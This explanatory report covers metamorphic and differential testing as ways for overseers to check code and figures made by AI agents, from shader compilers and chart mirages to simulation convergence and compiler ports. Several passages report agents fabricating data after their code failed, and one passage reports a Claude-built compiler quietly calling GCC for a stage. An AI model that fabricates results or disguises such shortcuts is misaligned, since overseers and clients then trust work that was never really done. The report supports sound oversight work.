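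### How often people could see the difference

Donaldson and colleagues also checked whether people could see the differences their comparator flagged. They used 975 pairs of images from the eight combinations with nearly complete results, with one image in each pair from an original shader and one from a shrunken variant. Three researchers looked at every pair for a few seconds and said whether the images were identical.

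At least two of the three raters called 407 of the flagged pairs identical, so by this measure 42% of the flagged pairs were false alarms. The raters disagreed about 123 pairs, or 13%, which shows that people do not always agree even on whether two pictures look the same.

The false-alarm rate also varied a lot between systems. On one Intel computer, 6 of 47 pairs were false alarms when the shaders ran directly on the desktop driver. With the same chip and driver, 148 of 181 pairs were false alarms when the shaders ran in Chrome, which translated them for a different graphics system. A threshold that works well on one system may therefore be nearly useless on another.

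A visible difference doesn't prove that the compiler is at fault either, because some shaders turn tiny rounding differences into large changes in the picture. The study also didn't measure how often the comparator missed a visible difference. For that, people would have had to rate a much larger set of pairs, including those it had passed.

Donaldson recalls that a simple image comparison was enough to tolerate small rounding differences while still catching major faults. That seems fair for finding bugs, where someone looks at each shrunken pair before reporting it. But a 42% false-alarm rate among the flagged pairs would be too high for an overseer who wanted to accept or reject work automatically.

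### From research tool to conformance tests

Google bought the developers' company in 2018 and used the tool, by then called GraphicsFuzz, to find gaps in the Vulkan Conformance Test Suite. A driver's maker may use the Vulkan name only if the driver passes this suite, which had over 550,000 tests by 2020. Any fault that GraphicsFuzz found in a driver that had passed was one the suite had missed.

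*Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production* (Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson, 2020) describes the first 18 months. The suite gained 122 tests that had exposed faults in drivers or related tools, and 113 that reached driver code no earlier test had run. New tooling cut the time between a testing run and the submission of a set of tests from one or two days to one or two hours. People still had to tidy the shaders and explain each test.

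The team decided not to run GraphicsFuzz itself as part of the suite. Driver makers want a fixed set of tests that behaves the same way every time, and a mistake in GraphicsFuzz could make a correct driver fail. The team also wanted experts to be able to understand every test, which ruled out large random shaders.

Tests for wrong images were harder to add than tests for crashes. The team first needed a way for the suite to compare images, so they tried several methods, including SSIM, on image pairs that they wanted to count as similar or different. Histograms matched or outperformed most of the others. They failed only on some handmade pairs where one image was a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, because a histogram doesn't record position. The team accepted this limitation and set a generous tolerance, since they preferred missing some faults to raising false alarms.

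The team then submitted several tests that compared an original shader with a variant. A reviewer quickly questioned one of them because rounding might explain the difference. The team withdrew all the tests and simplified each by hand into a single short shader that should paint the whole image red. The metamorphic relation had led the team to the fault, but they no longer needed it once they understood the fault, because these final tests have an answer key.

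The number of failures is also a poor measure of the number of faults. The team could group driver crashes by the function in which they occurred. It had no similar way to group wrong images, so a hundred of them might have come from a hundred faults or from one.

### Faults that both runs share

A program can satisfy a relation and still be useless. Donaldson and colleagues give the example of a sine program that always returns 0. It satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), since both sides of each equation are 0. A compiler that turned every shader into a blank image would likewise never produce a wrong-image failure in GLFuzz.

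A program with a constant output satisfies every relation in which the output should stay the same. A tester can add a relation that a constant output breaks. For example, a sine program that always returns 0 fails sin²(x) + sin²(x + π/2) = 1, because the sum is 0. For images, the tester can use a mismatch test, such as recolouring a large object and checking that the image changes.

Less extreme faults can go undetected in the same way. On a Samsung Chromebook with an ARM chip, one original shader produced a flat image, while its variant produced a three-dimensional scene like the one other devices drew. The compiler had mistranslated the original, and the inserted code happened to prevent the mistake. If it hadn't, both images would have been flat and the test would have passed. The case also shows that a failed relation doesn't reveal which output is wrong.

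### Unstable inputs and wrong relations

Most of the seven mistaken reports in the 2017 campaign came from original shaders that were numerically unstable, meaning that a tiny rounding difference had a large effect on the image. Donaldson and colleagues describe a later case. A shader counted from 1 to 799 and added 0.2 to a value whenever the count was a multiple of 32. It treated the count as a multiple if the remainder after division by 32 was at most 0.01. GraphicsFuzz replaced 32 with 32 divided by an expression that should equal 1. Rounding made the expression very slightly different from 1, and the computed remainder jumped from 0 to almost 32. As a result, the shader never added the 0.2, and the image changed a lot.

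The team first thought this was a fault in SwiftShader, Google's software version of Vulkan. They later changed GraphicsFuzz to round the expression to the nearest whole number. Such a false alarm could still be useful to an overseer, because a shader this sensitive to rounding may look different on other devices.

Long loops also caused false alarms. Inserted code sometimes ran so long that the operating system stopped it, which left a black or incomplete image. GraphicsFuzz now limits every loop it inserts as live code to a small number of passes.

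The relation itself can also be wrong. Late in the 2017 campaign, the team discovered a bug in GLFuzz's vectorisation code that sometimes changed a shader's meaning. Correct uses of vectorisation had exposed a real fault in an Intel driver, but this bug had caused other failures. The team excluded every shrunken variant that still contained vectorisation from the 975 pairs. The program that shrinks failures had similar bugs, in which undoing one change damaged another, so people had to inspect the final shaders. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that found many publicly shared code transformations also accidentally change the meaning of the code.

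Donaldson calls metamorphic relations "partial specifications" and compares the argument that a transformation preserves meaning to a small theorem about the programming language. AI models have become good at writing mathematical proofs that a separate program can check, but that program can't detect when the theorem itself is the wrong one. Donaldson concludes that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever. This surely applies to metamorphic relations too, since they can also be misstated.

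### From compilers to code an agent wrote

GLFuzz tests the compiler, using shaders as input. An overseer who receives a 3D scene from an agent mostly trusts the compiler and wants to test the agent's code. Rewriting that code without changing its meaning wouldn't help much, because if the agent had drawn shadows on the wrong side of every object, each rewritten version would do the same.

The overseer has to change the code's inputs, such as the objects, lights and camera. The table lists some relations that a renderer for simple scenes should satisfy, each with an exception.

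| Change to the scene | Expected effect on the image | Example of an exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the camera, lights and all objects by the same amount | None | A pattern depends on absolute position |
| Mirror the whole scene from left to right | The image is mirrored | The program adds a caption afterwards |
| List two solid objects in the opposite order | None | Their surfaces coincide exactly |
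| Remove an object that is completely hidden behind a wall | None | The object casts a visible shadow |
| Make one lamp brighter | No pixel gets darker | The program adjusts the exposure automatically |

These scene relations are less certain than GLFuzz's six code transformations. The transformations follow from the definition of the shading language, so the developers could write them once and use them on any shader. Scene relations depend on what the particular program should do, and someone has to decide whether each exception applies.

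The comparator has to change as well. Suppose the agent's code should mirror the scene but draws the original image again. A histogram comparison would miss the fault, since a picture and its mirror image contain the same colours in the same amounts. Pixel comparison or SSIM would catch it unless the scene is nearly symmetrical.

Shrinking still works, but the tester removes objects and lights from the scene instead of undoing edits to code. If a scene with 500 objects fails and still fails with only two of them, the overseer can send the agent a much better bug report.

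GLFuzz's original approach remains useful when a picture looks wrong on only one device. If rewriting the shader in a way that shouldn't affect its output changes the picture there, the driver may be at fault. But a shader can pass through several translation tools before it reaches the chip, and Donaldson and colleagues often had difficulty working out which tool caused a wrong image.

None of these relations can show that the scene matches the client's request. If the client asked for a sunset and the agent delivered a noon scene, a renderer that draws that scene consistently will pass every test in the table.

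### Relations proposed by language models

Writing relations for each new project takes time and knowledge of the subject. Terragni suggests that teams that use language models in their software start with five to ten relations specific to their system. A language model can propose candidate relations, and several studies have measured how good these candidates are.

Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies on metamorphic testing and language models and describe mixed early results. When researchers asked ChatGPT to propose metamorphic relations for nine systems, some were correct, but a large share were vague, unjustified or wrong. More structured prompting has worked better. In one study of a thermal-hydraulic safety program, researchers had the model check its own proposals and revised the prompts after expert feedback. This method found all 44 relations that experts had identified and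 24 more.

Models can also write the code that applies a relation. One group had a model test graphics on embedded devices using the rule that a line should look the same as a rectangle with a height of 1. The model wrote the C++ commands to draw both shapes.

*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process on a larger scale. Three language models proposed relations and built them into new versions of ten existing programs that feed random inputs to software libraries. The researchers checked the 3,475 proposed relations by hand and judged 77.3% of them applicable. Only about half of the 12,351 new test programs (6,228) compiled and ran properly. These reached 18.7% more of the paths through the libraries' code than the original programs did, and triggered 1,528 distinct crashes. Some of the crashes may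 not be faults in the libraries, since a wrong relation can also stop a test program.

Screening can remove some of the bad proposals before a person sees them. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to look for relations between functions that belong together, such as the rule that decrypting an encrypted message should restore the original. The tool then seeded faults into copies of the program and ran each proposed test on many inputs. A valid test should pass at least as often on the original program as on the faulty copies, so the tool filtered the proposals by this comparison. It produced valid tests for over 90% of the tasks, and these tests found 22 of 50 real bugs. It raised 36.56% fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with.

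These results come from ordinary software, where a test can often compare values exactly. With images, the comparison would add its own errors. The models have improved since some of these experiments, so the share of valid relations may now be higher. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a "validity bottleneck" may partly replace the difficulty of thinking up relations, because some of a model's proposals sound plausible but are wrong.

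An overseer may be able to manage this bottleneck. If a model proposed 20 relations for a renderer and 77% were applicable, about five would be unsuitable. The overseer could read all 20 in a few minutes and then use the good ones to check thousands of images. A relation proposed by the agent that wrote the code deserves extra suspicion, because the relation and the code may rest on the same misunderstanding.

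Some relations need less trust because people can prove them. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) presents mathematical optimisation as a rare field with an endless supply of provable relations, whereas testers in other fields usually guess relations or mine them from existing material. Geometry probably offers a smaller supply for graphics. Moving a whole scene and its camera together preserves every distance and angle between them. If a renderer uses only those distances and angles, the first relation in the scene table follows mathematically, apart from rounding.

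## Metamorphic checks on charts and scientific plots

Metamorphic relations are often easier to find for charts than for 3D scenes. A chart's input is usually a table, and it's fairly simple to work out how the chart should change, if at all, when the table is edited, such as by shuffling its rows.

### From a table to a conclusion

A plotting script selects data, computes values such as averages, and encodes those values as positions, lengths or colours. A viewer then reads the chart and draws a conclusion. Faults can occur at any of these stages.

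| Stage | Example of a relation | Example of a fault it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data selection | Adding rows that the script should filter out changes nothing | The filter is missing |
| Computation | Duplicating every row leaves the averages unchanged | The script divides by a fixed number of rows |
| Visual encoding | Making the marks slightly transparent barely changes the picture | Some bars hide others behind them |
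| Reading by a viewer | None, because the program has already finished | |

The relations correspond only roughly to the stages. Each test runs the whole script, so an error in the computation can also break a relation meant to check the encoding.

### One chart with three faults

Suppose an agent is charting an experiment on three fertilisers, A, B and C, with nine plants for each. The client wants the average height after eight weeks, with error bars for the population standard deviation, which measures how much the plants in a group vary. The agent's script has three faults. It puts the averages under the wrong labels, draws the wrong error bars, and uses the four-week heights instead of the eight-week ones. The four-week averages are 40 cm for A, 55 cm for B and 47 cm for C, and each group has a standard deviation of 6 cm.

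The labels are wrong because the script sorts them alphabetically but computes the averages in the order the groups first appear in the file. That order is B, A, C, so the chart shows 55 cm for A, 40 cm for B and 47 cm for C, and nothing about it looks odd. If the overseer shuffles the rows and the groups first appear in the order C, A, B, the bars change to 47, 40 and 55 cm, which exposes the fault.

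One shuffle might miss the fault. The groups can first appear in six different orders, all equally likely here, so a shuffle has a one in six chance of keeping the original order and leaving the chart unchanged. With five shuffles, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 1 in 7,800. Shuffling would also reveal the fault if the original file happened to list the groups alphabetically. The first chart would then be correct, but the script would mislabel the groups in the next file that listed them in a different order.

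According to the caption, the error bars show standard deviations, but the script draws standard errors, which measure how precisely the data determine each average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of plants, so it is 6/√9 = 2 cm. Shuffling the rows changes neither quantity, but duplicating every row changes only the standard error. The population standard deviation is √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/n), where the xᵢ are the heights and x̄ is their average. It stays at 6 cm because the sum and n both double. The standard error falls to 6/√18, or about 1.41 cm, so the error bars shrink when they should stay the same length.

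An image comparison might miss this, because each end of an error bar moves by only about three pixels if the vertical axis covers 80 cm in 400 pixels. Comparing the numbers that the script passes to the plotting library is safer, but it also needs a tolerance, because many programs compute the *sample* standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of n. Duplicating the rows would lower it from 6.36 to 6.17 cm. A tolerance of 5% would accept that 3% drop and still catch the standard error, which falls by 29%.

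Neither check catches the wrong column, because shuffling and duplication have the same effect on a chart of four-week heights as on one of eight-week heights. To catch it, the overseer can add 10 cm to every eight-week height and leave the other columns alone. All the bars should rise by 10 cm, but this script's chart wouldn't change. This check requires the overseer to know which column the client meant, whereas the other two work on almost any bar chart of averages.

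The table treats each fault separately and adds two that none of these checks can catch.

| Fault | Shuffle the rows | Duplicate every row | Add 10 cm to the eight-week heights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averages under the wrong labels | caught | missed | missed |
| Standard errors labelled as standard deviations | missed | caught | missed |
| Four-week heights instead of eight-week heights | missed | missed | caught |
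| Vertical axis starts at 35 cm | missed | missed | missed |
| The agent invented the heights | missed | missed | missed |

### Visualization mirages

*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) applies metamorphic testing to charts. It defines a *visualization mirage* as a chart that seems at first glance to support some message, although a closer look at the chart, data or analysis would cast serious doubt on that message. Obviously broken charts don't count, since they are unlikely to mislead anyone.

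They build on work by Kindlmann and Carlos Scheidegger, who argued that how much a picture changes should match how important the change in the data is. A chart that looks very different when the data are essentially the same is a *hallucinator*. A chart that looks the same when the data are very different is a *confuser*. The mislabelled fertiliser chart is a hallucinator because its bars depend on the order of the rows. The chart of the wrong column is a confuser because it ignores the eight-week heights.

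McNutt and colleagues wrote four tests for charts made with Vega-Lite, a charting language. One of these, *Shuffle*, reorders the data rows and counts the pixels that change, with an adjustable threshold. In a crowded scatterplot of national statistics, it revealed that some points were hiding others, with row order determining which ended up on top.

The other three tests apply to bar charts, and their comparator checks only the order of the bars by height. *Bootstrap* randomly resamples the rows behind each bar, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. *Contract records* randomly removes rows until every bar has as many as the bar with the fewest. In both tests, the order of the bars should usually stay the same. *Randomize* shuffles the values across categories, which should usually change the chart a lot. If it doesn't, the original differences may have been due to chance.

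A single failure in one of these random tests means little, so the tester repeats each test (100 times in the team's examples) and decides how many runs have to pass. These tests mostly check whether a conclusion is robust, not whether the script is correct. In the fertiliser data, B should stay ahead of C, and C ahead of A, in roughly 99% of bootstrap samples. But a script that reads the wrong column can produce a ranking that is just as stable.

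One of the team's examples shows how a mirage can remain after a sensible correction. A chart of total energy use across countries shows a false sharp fall in 2012, because far fewer countries have records for that year. Plotting the average instead produces a false jump that year, because the remaining records all come from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy. Contracting every year to the same number of countries would probably expose the problem with the total, but it wouldn't expose the problem with the average, which depends on which countries are missing and not on how many.

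The team also tested 600 synthetic data sets, each drawn as two bars. They varied the second bar's average, number of rows, outliers and spread, and measured how much the difference between the bars changed under each test. As expected, the bars became less stable as the team moved the averages closer together, removed rows, added outliers or increased the spread. They left out the shuffle test because it never changed these simple charts.

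The abstract's claim that metamorphic testing can "reliably identify mirages" seems stronger than this evidence supports. In the simulation, instability rose with the severity of the problem. But the team did not set a threshold and count how many charts fell on the wrong side of it, so the rates of misses and false alarms are unknown.

McNutt and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The tests can take tens of seconds on very large data sets, and they rely on the charting library itself being correct. For some faults, such as an upside-down axis, reading the chart's specification is simpler than changing the data and comparing pictures. Some mirages may never be testable.

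### Simulation images and the rate at which errors shrink

A simulation usually computes values at the points of a grid, and a plotting program fills in the space between them. Both steps are approximations, so the picture is never exactly right. But if the programs are correct, the error should shrink at a predictable rate as the grid gets finer. Testing this requires a problem with a known answer. Testers can create one by first choosing the answer, called a *manufactured solution*, and then building the problem from it.

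*Verifiable Visualization for Isosurface Extraction* (Etiene, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2009) tested six programs that draw isosurfaces. An isosurface joins all the points in space where some quantity, such as temperature, has the same value. It is a three-dimensional version of a contour line on a map.

The team chose the sphere x² + y² + z² − 1 = 0 as the correct answer. They evaluated the left side of this equation on a grid with spacing h, had each program draw the surface, and measured the largest error E. They repeated the test several times, halving the spacing each time. The error should follow E ≈ αhᵖ, where α is a constant and p is the *order of accuracy*. Taking logarithms gives log E ≈ log α + p log h, so the slope of a straight line fitted to log E against log h estimates p.

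For programs that draw straight lines between grid points, the team worked out that p should be 2 for the surface's position and 1 for its normals (the directions it faces, which affect its shading). Halving the grid spacing should therefore cut the position error to a quarter and the direction error to a half. The table shows the measured slopes for three of the programs.

| Program | Position (expected 2) | Direction (expected 1) |
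| --- | --- | --- |
| VTK Marching Cubes | 1.94 | 0.93 |
| Dual Contouring, original | 1.02 | −0.11 |
| Dual Contouring, repaired | 1.96 | 0.96 |
| Macet, original | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Macet, repaired | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Dual Contouring and Macet both had a fixed limit on the number of steps in a search routine, which stopped the error from shrinking on fine grids. Both worked properly on coarse grids, so tests on coarse grids alone would have missed the fault. The team couldn't find a fix for Macet that kept its triangles well shaped.

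Macet fits smooth curves between grid points instead of straight lines, and these match a sphere so well that almost no error is left to shrink. Its slope of 0.03 after the repair therefore doesn't show that it is still faulty. On a more complicated surface, its error fell at the expected rate except on the finest grids. A simple test surface can also hide a fault, as when the original Dual Contouring program passed the position test on a flat plane.

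Engineers test simulations the same way. *A High Order Stabilized Solver for the Volume Averaged Navier-Stokes Equations* (2022) describes a fluid-flow program whose developers checked it against manufactured flows. These flows could be physically unrealistic, but they had to be complicated enough to test the whole program.

The method can also work without a known answer. In *Verifying Volume Rendering Using Discretization Error Analysis* (2014), Etiene, Jönsson and colleagues tested *volume rendering*, which turns three-dimensional data such as a medical scan into an image. For each pixel, the program follows a ray through the data and adds up light and opacity in small steps. The team repeatedly halved the step size and compared each image with the next. In a correct program of this type, the largest difference between successive images should halve each time. Checking this metamorphic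 relation takes at least three images. But it can't catch a program that converges on the wrong picture. If every pixel were half as bright as it should be, the differences would still halve each time.

These tests found problems in VTK and Voreen, two widely used visualization packages. One VTK routine followed some rays through only half of the data, which left dark lines in a scan of a carp. Another took between 195 and 199 steps instead of 200, which the test detected even though no one could see the difference in the image. Voreen sampled its data at slightly wrong positions, and its developers confirmed the bug. The test also flagged a deliberate shortcut in Voreen that stops following some rays early to save time, so an unexpected rate is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is a bug.

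The team also seeded faults in VTK to see what the tests would miss. The tests at first missed a fault that affected only green and blue, because they measured only red. They also missed a fault that swapped two coefficients, because the coefficients were equal in the test data. The improved tests caught both faults, but no version caught a loop with a slightly wrong range.

A picture can also have the right shape in most places but the wrong number of holes. In *Topology Verification for Isosurface Extraction* (2012), Etiene, Nonato and colleagues ran isosurface programs on 1,000 random data sets and checked features such as the number of separate pieces, holes and enclosed spaces. A program called MC33 passed the earlier tests of geometry but failed these, partly because of a coding mistake in its table of cases. An early version of another program, MCFlow, got the number of pieces and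 holes right but the shape wrong.

An overseer could ask an agent for simulation code that accepts different grid sizes, run it at four or five of them, and check whether the error shrinks at the expected rate as the grid gets finer. The hard part is working out that rate. In the isosurface study, Etiene and colleagues spent more time on this and on looking for sources of error than on the tests themselves, though current AI models could probably help. A match with the expected rate is evidence that the code solves its equations correctly, but the equations may still describe the real system poorly.

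### Faults in figures that AI models make

*AstroVisBench* (Joseph, Husain and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make faulty scientific figures. Its 432 data-processing tasks and 432 plotting tasks came from 110 notebooks (documents that combine code, text and figures) that two astronomy institutions had published as tutorials.

For the processing tasks, the researchers compared the values needed for a plot with those from the original code. For the plotting tasks, a vision judge compared each new figure with the original. It counted an error as minor if a small adjustment or a clearer request would fix it, and as major if the figure conveyed very different information. To check the judge, astronomers rated 270 figures by hand. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with theirs on a subset that several astronomers had rated.

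The table shows what happened in the plotting tasks, as percentages of all tasks. The rows don't all add up to exactly 100.

| Model | Code crashed | Did not produce exactly one figure | No error | Minor error | Major error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.1 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 28.9 | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 34.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 14.6 | 19.2 |
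| o3-mini | 30.3 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 23.4 | 28.5 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 28.7 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 35.4 | 3.7 | 10.4 | 20.1 | 29.9 |
| QwQ | 60.9 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

Of the Gemini 2.5 Pro figures that the judge rated, about 41% had major errors and only 22% had no errors. The model's code crashed least often on the processing tasks, but three other models reproduced more of the required values when their code ran.

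The astronomers noticed that models repeatedly ignored conventions such as the usual order of sky coordinates on an axis, chose unsuitable scales, cut off part of the data, failed to bring out faint features, and made labels too small to read. Shuffling or duplicating the data would reveal few of these faults. A rule that every data point must fall inside the axes would catch data cut off by mistake, and a minimum text size would catch the tiny labels, but writing a rule about astronomy's conventions requires knowledge of astronomy.

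These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably make fewer errors and may make different kinds. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorts the mistakes models make when analysing scientific data. Two older Llama models chose the wrong variables, often more than 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 and some other stronger models did this less, and their remaining mistakes were mostly in choosing or applying a method. In the fertiliser example, the wrong column is a mistake about variables, and the standard errors are a mistake about method. If plots follow the same trend, relations that test the computation should become more useful, though many wrong methods will satisfy them.

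*DEEPCHART* (2026) uses the term *hidden hallucinations* for mistakes in selecting or computing data that don't show in the finished chart. The benchmark scores the extracted data, the computed data and the drawn chart separately. An overseer can similarly have the agent save its data after each stage, which makes it faster to find the stage that caused a failed check.

Diagrams are harder to check than plots. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, consider standard plots of results the most tractable kind of figure, because structured data and runnable code can support them. A diagram of a method may have no underlying table to shuffle. *SciFig* (2026) describes an automatically generated diagram that was neatly laid out but missing a node. The system's feedback process corrected overlaps and alignment well, but was less reliable at checking whether the content was right.

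### Faults that no relation on the data reaches

A metamorphic relation can test whether a script draws the requested chart correctly, but not whether that chart suits the client's purpose. Suppose the client grows tomatoes and wants to know which fertiliser to buy. A flawless chart of eight-week heights would pass every check, but the tallest plants may not produce the most fruit.

A misleading axis can also be consistent with the data. If the fertiliser chart's vertical axis starts at 35 cm, the bar for 55 cm is four times as tall as the bar for 40 cm, although the plants are only 38% taller. A rule that bar charts must start at zero would catch this without a second run. For other charts, the right range depends on the viewer's purpose. McNutt and colleagues show the men's 100-metre world record over the past century on two vertical scales, one that makes the record look almost constant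 and one that shows steady improvement. Which one is misleading depends on how much one second matters to the viewer.

Shuffling or duplicating rows also cannot reveal that the agent made up the data. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, found several cases of made-up data. The agents wrote plausible simulation code that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. They then filled the output files using simplified formulas, fixed values or hand-fitted curves instead of finding out why the code had failed. The files had the required format, so the fabrication was hard to detect from them alone.

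Agents can also introduce false data when they copy from another source. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that left out some points and made up others when reading measurements off a published figure, and expressed no doubt about its accuracy. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents were most likely to fabricate when a tool returned incomplete or misleading data, which they often accepted without retrying. When agents retried a visibly failing call at least three times, they fabricated an answer in 7% of cases and admitted failure in 82%.

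To catch fabricated data, the overseer has to check how the data file was produced. If it supposedly came from a simulation, the overseer can rerun the simulation with different settings and check that the results change as they should. Fixed values wouldn't change. If the data are measurements, the overseer needs the original records. Agents' developers often don't supply enough for these checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

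## Differential testing and the problem of shared mistakes

A metamorphic test compares a program only with itself, so it can miss a fault that affects every run in the same way. Differential testing compares the program with another that should give the same output. In the fertiliser example, an overseer could give the same data and request to a second agent and compare the two charts. If the second agent used the eight-week heights and labelled the bars correctly, the comparison would expose both of the first agent's mistakes, and the overseer wouldn't have to think of a relation for either. But if both agents misread the request in the same way, their charts would match and the test would pass.

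### Comparing C compilers

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers. A generator wrote a random C program, several compilers translated it, and the test system ran the compiled versions. If the compiler under test crashed, ran forever or gave a different result from the others, the system kept the program for a person to examine. The engineers then looked for the shortest version that still showed the problem.

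A compiler rejects most random text at once, so such text tests very little of the compiler. The engineers therefore generated tests at seven levels of quality, from random characters to complete programs that print their results. Even simple inputs revealed faults. One compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1, and another crashed on the number 1E1000.

Two correct compilers can also disagree, because the C standard leaves some behaviour open. When compilers disagreed on a program, McKeeman's system reran the program with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the standard's rules. The system printed only a few digits of each decimal number so that rounding differences wouldn't count.

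A later tool, Csmith, avoids generating such programs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard, which make a program meaningless, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options. Csmith writes programs whose results depend on none of these. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from its variables, and the tester compares the checksums from different compilers. If there are three or more compilers and they disagree, the tester suspects those in the minority.

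In three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown faults. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. They even found that CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct, mistranslated some programs, although the faults were in parts the proofs didn't cover.

### Where to get a second opinion

A second opinion can come from four kinds of source, each with its own blind spot.

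| Second opinion | Example | What the comparison can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An older version | A web page before an agent rewrote its code | Faults that the old version already had |
| A rival product | Another browser or plotting library | Mistakes that both makers made |
| A slow, simple implementation | A program that finds the shortest path by listing every path | Faults that appear only on inputs too large for the simple program |
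| Another agent's independent attempt | A second script for the same chart | Misreadings that both agents share |

An older version of the program is often the easiest comparison to obtain. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how engineers at Google run the same input through two versions of a program. This method can only check behaviour that the new version was supposed to preserve.

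A second agent can nearly always make another attempt, so this is the most widely available source of comparison. It is probably also the source most likely to repeat the first agent's mistakes, especially if both agents use the same model.

### Ports, rewrites and graphics

Differential testing works best when a new program must behave exactly like an existing one. McKeeman recommends it for replacing old software, and it also suits *ports*, which are programs rewritten for another language or platform. The old program supplies the expected output for any input the tester can generate. Any difference is either a fault in the port or something the developers have to explain.

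Differential testing works badly for loosely specified graphics code such as shaders, which correct devices may draw differently. Donaldson and colleagues point out that the tester would need shaders that use much of the language but avoid every feature on which correct devices differ. This was easier for Csmith because it left out floating-point numbers, the usual way to store decimals, but shaders depend on them heavily.

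An agent's work often contains both kinds of output. If an agent moves a plotting script to a different library, the numbers behind the chart should stay the same, apart from rounding. The fonts and tick marks will probably change, which may be fine. The overseer can compare the numbers strictly and either compare the pictures more loosely or have a person check them.

### A compiler that agents checked against GCC

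Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Over two weeks, sixteen agents running the company's Claude model wrote a C compiler for just under $20,000. It was intended to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The agents could divide the work while many separate tests were failing, but compiling the kernel was one huge task. Every agent hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established compiler. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files, and if it didn't, the script recompiled some of them with GCC and tried again. With one faulty file among 1,000, halving the number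 of possible files each time would find it in about ten attempts.

This let each agent work on faults in different files. The agents needed a further search to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. The finished compiler could build a working kernel for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The comparison showed only whether the kernel worked, not how fast the compiled code ran or how well the compiler was designed. Even with all its optimisations on, Claude's compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimisations off. Carlini judged the compiler's source code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's standard. In a review for the software company Modular, Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, called it "a competent textbook implementation". Such judgements require knowledge of how compilers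 should be built.

Claude's compiler also used GCC, the reference it was tested against, to produce some of its output. An early stage of starting Linux on some processors needs code that fits in 32 kilobytes, and Claude's compiler produced over 60. The agents had their compiler call GCC for this stage instead, which Carlini describes as cheating. Comparing the code for this stage with GCC's wouldn't reveal the problem, because GCC would have produced both.

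### An audio codec that nobody had to judge by ear

An audio codec compresses sound and restores it later. The Opus codec discards some detail to save space, so its quality ultimately depends on how the result sounds to people, which no simple rule can measure.

*There's something odd happening in software engineering*, by the developer 0x4d44, describes using Claude to port the Opus audio codec from C to Rust in 2026. The goal was output that matched the C version's bit for bit, so any difference counted as a fault and nobody had to listen to the results. Claude ported one function at a time and tested each by feeding the same generated inputs to both versions. The work took 24 days and included over 100 hours of this testing. The Rust version decoded audio about 5% faster than the C version on average and encoded it 2% slower.

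Comparing the port with the C version couldn't show whether Opus sounds good. If the C version handled some recording badly, a perfect port would handle it just as badly. That limit is acceptable when testing a port, but it would be a serious gap if the client had asked for a better codec.

The developer also asked OpenAI's Codex agent to build a version from the same brief, but dropped it early because Claude was further ahead. The developer therefore never used the Codex version as an independent check on Claude's work.

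0x4d44 found that the agents did much worse on interfaces, product decisions and software architecture, which have no reference to check against. While building an emulator of a small computer chip, Claude could check its work against the real chip. But its proposals for splitting the emulator across processor cores seemed clumsy, and some ran slower than the simple version.

### How much agreement is worth

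Suppose two programs are each wrong on a share p of inputs. Let X be 1 when the first program is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define Y in the same way for the second. The average of XY is then the probability that both are wrong, and X and Y each have variance p(1 − p). The correlation between their errors is therefore:

φ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging this gives:

P(both wrong) = p² + φp(1 − p)

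Assume for now that two wrong outputs always look alike. The programs then agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability that both are right is 1 − 2p + P(both wrong), so the chance that an agreed output is wrong is:

P(wrong | agree) = P(both wrong) / (1 − 2p + 2P(both wrong))

If two programs are each wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1² = 1% of inputs. They agree on 82%, so an output they agree on has a 0.01/0.82 = 1.2% chance of being wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of inputs and they agree on 91%. The chance that an output they agree on is wrong rises to 0.055/0.91 = 6%.

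The table shows what happens with 1,000 outputs.

| Correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Programs disagree | Chance that an agreed output is wrong |
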